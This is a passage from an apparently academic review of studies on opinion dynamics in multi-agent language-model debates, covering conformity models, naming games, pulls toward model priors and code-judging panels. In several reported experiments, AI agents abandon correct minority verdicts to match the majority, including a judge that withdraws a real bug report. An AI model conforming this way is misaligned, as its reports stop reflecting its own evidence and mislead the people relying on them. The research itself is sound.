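In *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), Estornell and Liu assume that a model first infers an underlying idea from the question and the other agents' responses, then writes its answer from that idea alone. Each response that fits an idea multiplies the idea's weight, which gives a majority far more power than it has in the urn model, where each answer adds one ball.

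Suppose each "sell" answer is twice as likely under the idea "welfare comes first" as under "the promise binds", and each "keep" answer the reverse. Seven "sell" answers and three "keep" answers then double the odds in favor of welfare a net four times, so an agent with no view of its own now favors welfare by 16 to 1. An agent that started out favoring the promise by 10 to 1 ends up favoring welfare by 1.6 to 1. With a hundred agents split in the same proportion, seventy to thirty, the odds double a net forty times, to about a trillion to one, which is enough to outweigh almost any initial preference for the promise.

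Estornell and Liu prove more generally that as the number of similar responses grows, a single shared idea comes to determine what the model writes next, and the minority's responses and even the question lose their influence. They also prove that the probability of the leading idea changing between rounds approaches zero as the number of copies of one model grows. If many agents share a misconception, expected accuracy falls as their number rises. Adding different models may not help, because models learn from overlapping training data.

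These theorems describe limits for very large groups and give no figure for a debate between five agents. They also assume that a response matters only for the idea behind it. An agent's report of the sister's wish to keep the promise would therefore influence the others only if it changed which idea they inferred. The multiplication is reasonable only if the responses are independent pieces of evidence, and answers from copies of one model are not independent.

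### A threshold for conformity

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) adapts a model from the physics of magnets, where neighboring atoms tend to align. The model has an adjustable parameter for how strongly agents conform, which covers the range between copying views in proportion to how common they are and always adopting the majority view.

Write +1 for one answer and −1 for the other, and let m be the average over the group. A 60–40 split gives m = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The majority pulls each agent with a force Jm, where J is the strength of conformity, and the agent's own lean adds a force h. A number β says how reliably the agent goes where the total force points. When β is low, its choice is mostly noise. The probability of answering +1 is

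e^(β(Jm + h)) / (e^(β(Jm + h)) + e^(−β(Jm + h))).

Subtracting the probability of answering −1 gives the expected answer, which is the hyperbolic tangent of β(Jm + h). In a large group the actual average stays close to the expected one, so

m(t+1) = tanh[β(Jm(t) + h)].

The hyperbolic tangent is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that nearly equals its input when the input is small. If agents have no lean and the split is close to even, each round therefore multiplies m by about βJ. A small majority grows if βJ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Random copying falls at the boundary between these cases because it leaves the expected m unchanged.

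The table shows three invented cases. In the last one, the model behind the agents is slightly biased toward the minority's answer (βh = 0.15), so an agent facing an evenly split group would choose that answer 57 percent of the time.

| Round | Majority's share, βJ = 1.5, no lean | Majority's share, βJ = 0.8, no lean | Minority's share, βJ = 1.5, lean toward the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
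| 1 | 64.6% | 57.9% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 77.4% | 55.0% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 53.2% | 71.5% |
| 10 | 92.9% | 51.0% | 95.2% |

With strong conformity and no lean, the split grows from 60–40 to about 93–7 and stays there. The equation gives agents no memory of where they started, so the remaining 7 percent are those that happen to deviate from the majority in a given round, and they may be different agents in the next.

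With weak conformity, the group decays to an even split, even if it started at 95–5. Half the agents then answer "keep the house" because they choose almost at random, so the group's answers no longer reflect how many agents held each value at the start. In the last column, a minority of 40 percent takes over the group because the model's slight bias toward the minority's answer outweighs the modest majority. Someone who saw only the starting and final shares might attribute this change to the minority's arguments.

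To apply the equation to debates, Okawa replaces J with an agent's conformity multiplied by the number of other answers it sees, and β with one divided by the sampling temperature. Consensus should therefore form more easily when agents read more answers or run at a lower temperature. In debates among three to ten agents, random variation makes consensus rise gradually instead of abruptly at the threshold.

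### Temperature and mixed groups

Okawa tested these predictions on two practical tasks, each with seven rounds of debate. In one, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built stock portfolios, and Okawa measured how heavily they favored US stocks. In the other, six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether a response written by GPT-3.5 or one written by GPT-4 was better, and she measured how often they favored their own model's response.

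At a temperature of 0.1, modest leanings in the first answers turned into a biased consensus within one or two rounds. At 0.8 and 1.4 the groups resisted this better. Performance, measured by the portfolios' returns relative to the global stock market and the judges' agreement with human ratings, also suffered below 0.5. In another experiment, agents in the same group had slightly different temperatures, such as 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. These groups were less biased and performed better than groups with a single temperature.

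In simpler tasks, agents chose between the symbols O and I, or decided whether Jane or John should get a set of duties at work. Okawa had tighter control over these tasks and could add an artificial lean toward either option. Across eleven models, low temperatures tended to turn even weak leans into near-unanimity.

Some of that unanimity may not come from conformity. In Okawa's equation, lowering the temperature strengthens an agent's own lean as well as the pull of the group. An agent that chooses an option 65 percent of the time at temperature 1, without any influence from others, chooses it more than 99 percent of the time at temperature 0.1. Ten such agents would nearly always agree even if they never read each other's answers. The increase in bias after the first round does suggest interaction, because an effect of temperature alone would already appear in the first answers. When Okawa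 fitted the equation to debates about the duties at work, the estimate of conformity was clearly positive for DeepSeek and the Llama models but negative for the GPT models. This suggests that a GPT group's consensus on that task came more from the model's own lean than from imitation.

Mixing models weakened the consensus. Okawa ran groups of three agents at temperature 1.2 and varied the artificial lean. The final average m ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups of three identical models, but only from −0.5 to 0.2 in groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek. The equation explains this because models with different leans and degrees of conformity have different tipping points. Such a mixture delays the loss of a minority value, but the value has lasting support only if one of the models leans toward it.

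All these experiments reduce each answer to one of a few options and give agents a short memory. They don't record whether the group's reasons changed or whether a dissenting reason remained in the text.

### Naming games

Tanaka's test with made-up labels was a naming game, a standard experiment on how conventions form. In another version, players meet in pairs and try to say the same word, and it doesn't matter which word. If the group still comes to favor one word over another, persuasion can't be the cause.

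Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 language-model agents play such a game with letters of the alphabet. In each interaction, two randomly drawn agents each chose a letter from the same list. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but didn't mention the larger group. With ten letters to choose from, groups using three of the four models had reached a group-wide convention by about the fifteenth round.

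Which letter won depended partly on a bias that emerged as the agents interacted. With only Q and M on the list, agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time in their first interaction, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Asking a single agent for its preference would therefore not have revealed the bias. By the third interaction, agents chose M 56.3 percent of the time. The bias came from an asymmetry in how the model reacts to experience. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 percent of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 percent of the time.

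Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended the game to words with social meaning. They used eleven pairs, such as "her" and "his" or "straight" and "gay", and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. Running thousands of live agents would have cost too much, so they extracted the probability that each model chooses each word, for every possible memory of up to five interactions, and used these probabilities to simulate the agents. The simulations closely matched the behavior of live agents.

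In groups of 24, interaction amplified some of the models' individual leanings, created new ones and reversed others. Agents that slightly favored "Mexican" over "American" at the start reached consensus on "Mexican" more often than their initial lean would suggest. Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" converged mostly on "African", and agents that favored "straight" on their own ended up agreeing on "gay". Models with nearly identical individual tendencies could reach consensus on opposite options. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", and groups of GPT and Llama agents on "his".

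The classical naming game, in which each agent has a fixed lean, produces only amplification. Creation and reversal must therefore come from the way language models respond to their memories. This makes it harder to test the underlying model's influence by comparing the group's final answer with the model prior. For example, a group of Llama agents that agrees on "gay" has reached the opposite of its model prior, even though the model's way of responding to its memories led the group there.

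### Group size

Flint and colleagues also varied the number of agents, from two to many thousands. Larger groups were more likely to settle on their favored word. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9 percent of the time in groups of three, 72.0 percent in groups of ten, 98.1 percent in groups of a hundred, and practically always in groups of a thousand. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about ten thousand for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Reversal can also depend on group size, as Llama agents switched from "straight" to "gay" only in groups of six or more.

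The explanation is close to Tanaka's. In a small group, a word that happens to be popular early on fills most agents' memories before the model's asymmetries can have much effect. In a large group, early accidents average out and the asymmetries determine the outcome. However, with "old" and "young" or "less" and "more", large groups of Llama agents could stay divided indefinitely, because their responses to memory pushed them away from consensus.

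These simulations suggest that when all agents run the same model and learn from each other's answers, a larger group is less likely to adopt a minority view that the model is biased against. Chance might still lead a group of ten to adopt the view, but not a group of ten thousand.

Results about words are weak evidence about values, though. An agent that says "gay" in this game is guessing what its partner will say, not expressing an opinion about anybody. It also earns points for agreeing, which an agent in a moral debate usually doesn't, and it can switch words without giving up anything it cares about. Flint and colleagues distinguish the bias they measure from misalignment with human values. The effect of group size persisted in a variant where agents gave brief reasons for their choices, but this was still a game about matching words. The results show that interaction alone can remove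 an option without any argument against it, and that tests of single agents can fail to predict which way a group will move. They don't show how often this happens when agents have moral reasons to keep an answer.

### Committed minorities

Agents in these games normally give up a word when it fails, but Ashery and colleagues also studied minorities that never give up theirs. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only successful interactions using one word, and then added agents that always used the other. In most of the tests, the added agents had thirty rounds to get the rest to switch.

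The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depended on the model and on which convention was already in place. In the easiest case, with Llama 3 in groups of 48, 2 percent was enough, or a single agent. In the hardest case, with Llama 2, it took 67 percent, a majority. Overturning the convention the model tended toward always took more committed agents than overturning its rival. Ashery and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment with people in which about 25 percent was enough. When there were too few committed agents, they kept using their own word and the rest of the group kept using the old one.

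Random copying has no such threshold. A single agent that never changes its answer would eventually convert any group, because every answer except its own can disappear. The language models in the naming game were harder to convert, since an agent that remembers four successes and one failure usually keeps the word that worked. The simulation by Akbar and colleagues, in which a program averaged the agents' beliefs, also showed no tipping point. Whether a small committed minority has a little influence, or none until it is large enough, therefore depends on how agents update.

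Committed agents of this kind can keep a minority value from disappearing, because they never stop voicing it. They don't necessarily persuade other agents, and even when the majority switches to their position, they may not be the cause. In the naming game, groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker of two conventions without any committed agents. If an experimenter had added a few dissenters to those groups, the minority would have appeared to overturn the majority, and only a run without the dissenters would have shown that the group was about to switch anyway.

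## Averaging models fitted to conversations between language models

The classical rules describe what happens to a minority if agents average opinions, return to their first opinion or ignore opinions far from their own. Researchers fit these rules to recorded conversations between language models to find out which of these behaviors the models show.

Each agent gets a starting opinion in its prompt and reads messages from its neighbors in a network. A scoring program turns every message into a number, giving each agent a series of opinions over time. For each candidate rule, the researchers choose the weights that best predict the agents' next opinions, usually by minimizing the sum of squared errors. Predicting conversations that were not used in the fitting is a harder test of the rule.

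One change in opinion isn't enough to tell which update rule an agent follows. Suppose an agent drops from 90 to 76 after reading a neighbor at 20. It may have given the neighbor a weight of 0.2, or it may have ignored the neighbor and moved 17.5 percent of the way toward a model prior of 10. If the same agent starts at 90 again and reads a neighbor at 100, averaging would raise its opinion to 92, while the pull toward the prior would still lower it to 76.

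### A pull toward a fixed opinion

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, added a pull of this kind to the Friedkin-Johnsen rule:

z(t+1) = λ_avg W z(t) + λ_0 z(0) + λ_b b.

z(t) lists the agents' opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, W holds the weights they give to themselves and their neighbors, and z(0) lists their starting opinions. The model adds b, a single fixed opinion for all agents, and λ_b is the strength of the pull toward it. The three λs add up to 1.

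Groups of 30 agents discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. All agents in a group ran the same small version of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3. On conversations not used for fitting, adding the pull to the model reduced the error in the predicted group average by 81 to 88 percent for Llama 3.1 and 56 to 66 percent for Qwen3, depending on the topic. For Gemma 3, the reduction ranged from 14 percent on climate change to 85 percent on vaccines. Adding anchoring to the initial opinion or a preference for like-minded neighbors helped little.

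In the fitted rules, an agent's own current opinion had 60 to 70 percent of the weight, b had 17 to 37 percent, the neighbors had 0.4 to 17 percent, and the initial opinion had at most 4 percent. A version without social influence, in which each agent drifts toward b by itself, often predicted about as well as the full rule. However, the pull toward b improved predictions of the group's average but not of the spread of opinions around it, and the survival of a minority depends on the spread too.

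### Where a steady pull ends

If agents have no anchor, even a weak pull eventually decides the outcome. Setting λ_0 to zero and subtracting b from both sides of the equation gives

z(t+1) − b = (1 − λ_b) W (z(t) − b).

Averaging with W can't increase the largest distance between any opinion and b, and multiplying by 1 − λ_b shrinks that distance every round. After t rounds, the starting opinions together have a weight of (1 − λ_b)^t, and b has the rest. If λ_b is 0.1, the starting opinions keep 35 percent of the weight after ten rounds and 12 percent after twenty.

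For the house, the ten agents' ratings averaged 41 and the model prior was 10. If all ten count equally, a pull of 0.1 brings the average down to 20.8 after ten rounds and 13.8 after twenty. The average is still falling toward 10 at round ten, but someone who looked only at that round could conclude that the majority had won, because its starting opinion was 20.

Anchoring gives the starting opinions a permanent share of the end point, equal to λ_0 / (λ_0 + λ_b). This share is about 12 percent for Llama 3.1 on gun control, which had the strongest anchoring that Probine and colleagues measured.

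The fitted pulls are much stronger than 0.1, but they apply to intervals of simulated time in which an agent may post several times or not at all, so they aren't directly comparable to pulls per round of debate. Probine and colleagues also warn that b may include effects of the prompts and the scoring as well as the model prior. Their program scores a post by comparing it with one text for the topic statement and one against it. On 100 posts about climate change, the scores agreed only moderately with human ratings and were noisiest for skeptical posts. An agent's opinion is the score of its prompt until it first posts, so a difference in style between prompts and posts could look like a pull.

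### Consensus in the wrong place

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) at EPFL, a Swiss university, found a similar pattern in much longer conversations. They ran groups of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents for 80 rounds on topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and euthanasia. They specified in each agent's prompt how much weight to give its own opinion and the others', so they could use the DeGroot rule to calculate exactly where each group should end up.

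The groups did approach consensus, with the standard deviation of opinions in the Bitcoin discussions falling from about 0.4 to about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the DeGroot rule predicted whether the final opinion would be for, neutral or against in only 32 percent of cases, which is no better than guessing. In further runs, Yazici and colleagues gave the groups a large majority for or against the topic. Groups that started out against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that started in favor could still turn against it. On veganism, the pattern was reversed. A majority was therefore more likely to keep its position when that position matched the model's own bias.

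The rule did closely predict how many rounds the agents took to halve their disagreement. In theory, this takes ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds, where λ₂ is the weight matrix's second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value. In the earlier example with a self-weight of 0.9, each round multiplied the gap by λ₂ = 0.875, so the gap halved about every five rounds.

This match also suggests that the pull toward a common opinion was weak in these groups, because a strong pull would have closed the gaps faster than the network alone. But even a weak pull of 5 percent per round would leave the starting opinions with less than 2 percent of their weight after 80 rounds.

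### A pull that fades

The calculation assumes that the pull stays constant. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) tested this assumption by allowing every influence to weaken over time. Two agents argued for five rounds about one of twelve statements, on subjects from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. After each step, the researchers asked the agents to rate their agreement on a five-point scale, then removed the question from their memory.

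Their statistical model separates the other agent's influence from three biases: a pull toward a fixed opinion on the topic, a tendency to agree with any statement, and a response to the first opinion voiced. In all six language models, the pull toward a fixed opinion explained more of the change in opinion than any other single influence. It generally led toward the answer the model gave when it was not assigned an opinion. Fine-tuning Mixtral on Telegram messages that expressed a particular view of climate change moved the pull toward that view, which is further evidence that the pull comes from the language model.

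Most of the movement in opinions happened in the first round or two, and for most models the influences faded within a few exchanges. If a pull starts at 0.3 and halves every round, the starting opinions keep about 51 percent of their weight however long the conversation lasts. A steady pull of 0.3 would leave them 3 percent after ten rounds. A weak pull that persists can therefore erase a minority opinion that would survive a stronger pull that fades quickly.

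Influence from the other agent tended to outweigh the pull of the model's own biases in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. Brockers and colleagues note that this partly reflects how small those biases were. These two models also changed their opinions least overall, so the result doesn't mean they are especially open to argument.

### Measuring susceptibility directly

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured influence by changing what an agent's neighbor says, rather than inferring it from a finished conversation. Yang gave an agent an opinion from 0 to 100, told it a neighbor's opinion and asked for an update, then repeated this with different numbers for the neighbor and fitted a straight line to the replies. The slope is the agent's susceptibility. If the susceptibility is 0.15, for example, raising the neighbor's number by 40 points raises the agent's reply by 6.

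The measured susceptibilities were 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.28 for Qwen3.7 Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. They hardly changed when Yang reworded the prompt or presented the number without attributing it to a neighbor. In the second comparison, DeepSeek's susceptibility was 0.47 to a neighbor's number and 0.50 to an unattributed one. The apparent conformity may therefore be a general tendency to adjust toward any number in the prompt.

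But susceptibility depends heavily on the setting. With five neighbors instead of one, it rose from 0.15 to 0.42 for Claude and from 0.18 to 0.67 for GPT-5.5. When a single neighbor gave a written argument instead of a number, susceptibility rose to 0.35 for GPT-5.5 but fell to 0.27 for DeepSeek.

### Telling averaging from the model prior

Yang also devised a test of whether a group's consensus comes from its members or from the model. It starts many groups at different average opinions and compares where they end. If p is the model prior, the theory predicts

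final average = (1 − κ) × initial average + κ × p,

where κ is the pull toward the prior divided by the sum of that pull and the weight on initial opinions. A line fitted to the results has a slope of 1 − κ. A slope of 1 means that the group averaged its members' opinions, and a slope of 0 means that it ended at the prior wherever it started.

The four models tested had slopes close to 1 on remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food, and their final averages stayed within 1.5 points of the initial ones. The models differed on settled facts. Groups of Claude and GPT-5.5 agents ended about 46 points below their starting average on the claim that the Earth is flat, and DeepSeek groups ended 18 points below. Claude and GPT-5.5 groups also moved 27 to 28 points against the claim that vaccines are harmful. Gemini groups still averaged their initial views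 on these claims, so a group that started out agreeing that the Earth is flat still agreed at the end.

A prior at the end of the scale makes the results harder to interpret, because opinions can't go below 0. Yang therefore added facts with answers in the middle, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (71). Qwen groups ended at the same value whether they started at 15 or 90. Claude and GPT-5.5 groups nearly did the same, while DeepSeek and Gemini groups averaged their opinions.

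The result on debatable claims is more relevant to minority values, and it is fairly encouraging because averaging at least keeps a minority's influence. But Yang's groups were small and ran for few rounds, and a slope near 1 doesn't rule out a slow drift. A pull of 1 percent per round would reduce the slope to 0.95 after five rounds and 0.45 after eighty.

### An earlier result reconsidered

Yang applied this test to a well-known finding. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had ten GPT-3.5 agents with different personas discuss 15 topics with known answers. In each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another reacted to it. On a scale from −2 to 2, opinions began evenly spread and ended at an average of −1.33 on false claims and 0.52 on true ones. Chuang and colleagues attributed this to the model's bias toward accurate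 information. Agents in a control that answered repeatedly without ever interacting showed a similar drift, which supports this explanation.

The starting majority did little to counter this bias. When eight of ten agents firmly denied that global warming was real and two firmly accepted it, the group eventually moved toward acceptance, which the model's prior favored. When all ten began as deniers, their opinions softened from −2 to −1.2, but they didn't switch to acceptance.

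Yang objects that Chuang and colleagues confuse real averaging on debatable claims with a model's prior on settled facts. This objection is partly overstated, because Chuang and colleagues used only topics with a known answer and listed this as a limitation. Yang also tested newer models on numerical opinions rather than rerunning the original experiment. Still, the differences between Gemini, DeepSeek and the other models show that only some language models drift toward the truth.

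Prompting can stop the drift. When Chuang and colleagues told agents to dismiss any information that contradicted their beliefs, the standard deviation of opinions about true claims was 1.49 at the start and 1.52 at the end. Yang gave five current models similar instructions in networks with two opposed communities, and the gap between the communities didn't shrink. Minority views survive under such instructions, but the agents holding them also stop responding to good reasons.

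### When discussion leaves agents apart

In the numerical experiments, agents with ordinary prompts usually moved together. Yang also ran free-text discussions in which six agents read each other's arguments for four rounds. Claude and GPT-5.5 groups converged to a final spread of 3 to 5 points on the 0-to-100 scale. DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups stayed 59 to 76 points apart.

The table sets these outcomes beside the earlier measurements. Yang doesn't report a flat-Earth result for Qwen.

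| Model | Susceptibility to one number | Shift on "the Earth is flat" | Slope on the Earth's water | Final spread in free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | −18 | 1.01 | 59–76 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | – | 0.00 | 59–76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0 | 1.01 | 59–76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | −46 | 0.10 | 3–5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | −46 | 0.07 | 3–5 |

The models that followed a single number most closely were the ones whose groups stayed divided. An agent's response to a whole group arguing in text better predicted whether its group would stay divided. That response was 0.22 for Claude and 0.21 for GPT-5.5, but no more than 0.01 for the other three models. Across sixteen models, a stronger response to the group was associated with a smaller final spread (correlation −0.70), though Mixtral 8x22B was one clear exception.

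DeepSeek moved 0.27 points for every point of difference with one written argument and almost not at all for a group. No classical averaging rule can produce this behavior, because an agent that follows such a rule and moves toward one neighbor must move at least as far toward five neighbors who share that neighbor's opinion. Yang suggests that some models respond to whether a group agrees and not only to what each member says. Yang acknowledges that the evidence for a general reversal across models is weaker.

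The models that converged also did not keep returning to their starting opinions. In Claude and GPT-5.5 groups, the initial opinion had a weight of at most 0.08 once Yang accounted for the agent's previous opinion. Probine and colleagues found similar weights in much smaller models. Disagreement lasted in these experiments because agents hardly changed their opinions, rather than because their initial opinions kept pulling them back as they took other agents' opinions into account.

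### Opinions that leave the starting range

The strongest evidence against pure averaging comes from groups that end outside the range of their members' initial opinions. Pokharel and Dantu had three agents diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms and revise their probabilities over five rounds. In one discussion among Llama 3.1 70B agents, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's initial estimate.

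They explain such cases with a hidden anchor, which each agent has in addition to its stated opinion:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + α × (x_j(t) − x_i(t)) + β_i × (b_i − x_i(t)).

Agent j is the only neighbor that agent i can read, and b_i is agent i's hidden anchor. Unlike b in Probine and colleagues' rule, b_i can differ between agents. The researchers infer it from how opinions change.

The probability of the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the initial range in 77 percent of Llama runs, but in only 23 percent of Qwen3-32B runs and 27 percent of gpt-oss-20b runs. The estimated pull was about equally strong in all three models. The difference was that Llama's anchors lay far outside the initial opinions. Llama was the least accurate of the three, so its anchors did not simply reflect better medical knowledge.

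On runs not used for fitting, the hidden anchor explained 44 percent of the variation in Llama's movements, compared with about 5 percent for the classical rules. It did not improve predictions for Qwen on average, and it made them much worse for gpt-oss. Pokharel and Dantu state that their positive result comes from only one model.

Agents could also leave the initial range without a hidden anchor if they treat agreement as new evidence. For example, two doctors who independently consider a diagnosis 60 percent likely may each reasonably become more confident on learning that the other agrees. Leaving the range therefore rules out averaging, but it does not establish that a model prior was the cause.

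### Why the studies disagree

In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an averaging model can fit discussions between language models well. To avoid the model prior, they had five agents discuss an invented question, "What kind of person is Noah?" The DeGroot rule fitted 20 rounds of discussion almost perfectly for DeepSeek V3 agents and least well for Mistral Large agents. In a version that kept the initial opinion in the prompt, average susceptibility ranged from 0.82 to 0.98, so agents gave their initial opinion at most 18 percent of the weight on average.

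| Study | What agents exchanged | How opinions became numbers | Rounds or steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probine and colleagues | Posts | Similarity to texts for and against | About 10 | Strong pull toward a fixed opinion |
| Yazici and colleagues | Short statements | Rating by a separate language model | 80 | Consensus that depends on the topic |
| Brockers and colleagues | Arguments in pairs | The agent's probabilities for five answers | 5 | Pull that usually fades |
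| Yang | Numbers or free text | Rating from 0 to 100 | 4 in free text | Averaging, model prior or lasting division |
| Pokharel and Dantu | Ranked diagnoses with reasons | Stated probabilities | 5 | Hidden anchor in one of three models |
| He and colleagues | Short messages | Sentiment classifier | 20 | Averaging with weak anchoring |

The topic explains part of the disagreement. A model has no settled view of an invented Noah to weigh against the other agents' messages. This fits Yang's finding that priors dominate on some settled facts. But the topic doesn't explain why Yang's groups averaged on nuclear power while the Gemini groups at EPFL drifted on Bitcoin and veganism. The number of rounds might explain that difference, because a bias too weak to notice in a short exchange can determine the outcome of an 80-round conversation. The EPFL groups also used an older model and exchanged text.

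Prompts also affect the results. In the EPFL study, open-minded agents were told that they "take other participants' opinions for granted". When Yazici and colleagues removed the numerical weights from the prompts, the final disagreement doubled. Probine and colleagues reminded agents of their assigned stance before every post, but the fitted weight on the initial opinion was still tiny. A fitted susceptibility therefore describes a model under particular instructions, and may change if the instructions are reworded.

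The quality of the fits also varies. He et al. estimated 20 free weights from a single 20-round discussion per model and didn't test them on new conversations. None of their candidate rules included a pull toward a fixed opinion, so the good fit can't rule out such a pull.

Their scores measure sentiment, meaning how positive a message sounds, which can differ from the position it takes. An agent that argues in sorrowful language for keeping the house might score as negative, and one that politely recommends selling might score as positive. If agents grow more polite as they talk, their scores would converge even if they still disagreed about what to do. Asking agents for a rating avoids this problem, but Brockers and colleagues found that some models tend to agree with both a statement and its negation. An apparent change of position can therefore depend on which version the researchers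 ask about.

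## Debate experiments on questions with a correct answer

When agents disagree about whether a piece of code works, running it shows who is right, whereas nobody can score a change of mind about the house as a correction or an error. On questions with a correct answer, researchers can compare how often correct and incorrect minority views disappear. If both disappear equally often, the procedure removes dissent regardless of its merit, and there is little reason to expect it to treat dissent about values any better.

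### A panel of seven judges

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven language models from seven companies judge whether each of 600 short programs was correct. Other models had written the programs for two public sets of coding problems, and Shu ran the full tests to determine the right verdicts. The judges first voted without seeing each other's verdicts. In each of three debate rounds, every judge read the other six judges' latest verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and voted again. The judges were not told who had given which verdict. Shu could follow 291 programs through all the rounds.

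| Round | Unanimous panels | Panels split 4–3 | Votes changed since the previous round | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.5% | 10 | – | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% |

Nearly all the convergence happened in the first round of debate. In a slightly larger sample from that round, 96.3 percent of changed votes moved toward the majority verdict among those the judge had just read. The share of votes that a model changed ranged from 0.7 percent for GLM-5-Turbo to 26.1 percent for Doubao-Seed-1.6.

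Accuracy improved by only two programs. This alone doesn't show that dissenters gave way for bad reasons, because a majority vote stays the same when a mistaken dissenter joins a correct majority. Of the 176 panels that were split at the start, 160 had a correct majority. The other 16, where the minority was right, are more informative. At least 14 of them ended in a unanimous wrong verdict, so correct minorities disappeared almost as reliably as mistaken ones. One judge that had caught a real bug withdrew its objection, writing, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

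The debate also removed disagreement that could have warned of errors. Before it, two thirds of the panel's errors came with a split vote, but by round three every error was unanimous. Shu measured the effect by replacing one judge's vote at a time with the result of running a fifth of the tests. Before the debate, this changed the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 substitutions, each time for the better. After the first round of debate, it never changed a decision. Rules for overturning a majority, such as the one in *Minority Sentinel*, also lose a useful signal when debate removes split votes.

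### What moved the judges

Shu then repeated the first round of debate under three other conditions, starting from the same initial votes. In one, judges received no information about their peers, only an instruction to take a careful second look. In another, judges saw their peers' real verdicts without the reasoning, and in the third they saw random verdicts with stock justifications. The table covers the 280 programs with usable votes in every condition.

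| What the judges saw | Unanimous panels | Share of the full debate's increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first vote) | 43.2% | – |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| No peers, only a request for a second look | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Real verdicts without reasoning | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Real verdicts with reasoning | 93.9% | 100% |

Most of the convergence therefore did not require peers. This may be partly because a dissenter that changes its vote on a yes-or-no question can only join the majority, so a panel converges whenever dissenters are less sure of their verdicts than the rest. The judges changed about a tenth of their votes in each of the four conditions, which suggests that peers mainly influenced the direction of the changes.

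When the verdicts were random, 89.5 percent of the changes followed the random majority. That figure may overstate the peers' influence. Shu drew "correct" 82 percent of the time, to match the rate in the judges' own first votes, so a judge that switched to "correct" for other reasons would usually have seemed to follow the majority.

The peers' reasoning raised unanimity by 4.3 percentage points, or 12 of the 280 programs. Even this small increase may not come from persuasion, because the reasoning also made the prompts longer.

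Other evidence suggests that models respond to the mere presence of an answer in the prompt. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a model switched to a wrong answer 91.6 percent of the time when a single line stated it without a speaker, and 51.3 percent of the time when a named speaker gave it. The rate was 74.7 percent with six repetitions of the line and 62.7 percent with six speakers. This resembles Yang's finding that models adjust about as much to an unattributed number as to a neighbor's.

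Shu's results come mostly from easy cases. Shu dropped a program whenever software could not extract a verdict from one of the judges' responses, and 277 of the 600 programs dropped out in the first round of debate. Of the dropped programs, 31.1 percent had started with a 4–3 split, compared with 3.7 percent of those that remained. The panel's first vote was also less accurate on the dropped programs (70.8 percent, against 92.0 percent). Most of the extraction failures came from Doubao-Seed-1.6. Without that judge, unanimity still rose from 55.4 to 95.3 percent in one round, but half the programs dropped out over the whole debate.

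Only 10 of the 291 panels started with three judges against four, so the experiment provides little evidence about large minorities. Comparing the first votes on all 600 programs with later votes on the programs that remained would have exaggerated the rise in unanimity by about 13 percentage points. A smaller test on 141 mathematics problems gave a similar result. Unanimity rose from 73.8 to 97.2 percent in one round, and the number of unanimous errors rose from one to seven.

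### Three agents over twelve rounds

*Who Convinced Whom* used smaller groups and longer debates. Each group consisted of three copies of one open model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B). The groups answered 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety, of which 1,700 had a reference answer. Most debates lasted three rounds, but on 600 questions they lasted twelve. In a control condition called reflection, each copy answered the same number of times and saw its own previous response but not the others'.

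Many groups started with two agents against one. When such a group became unanimous within three rounds, it settled on the lone dissenter's answer in 24 percent of cases for Qwen, 27 percent for Llama and 17 percent for Gemma. If every agent had copied a random member of its group in each round, the rate would have been about 27 percent. The figures for Qwen and Llama are within the margin of error of that rate.

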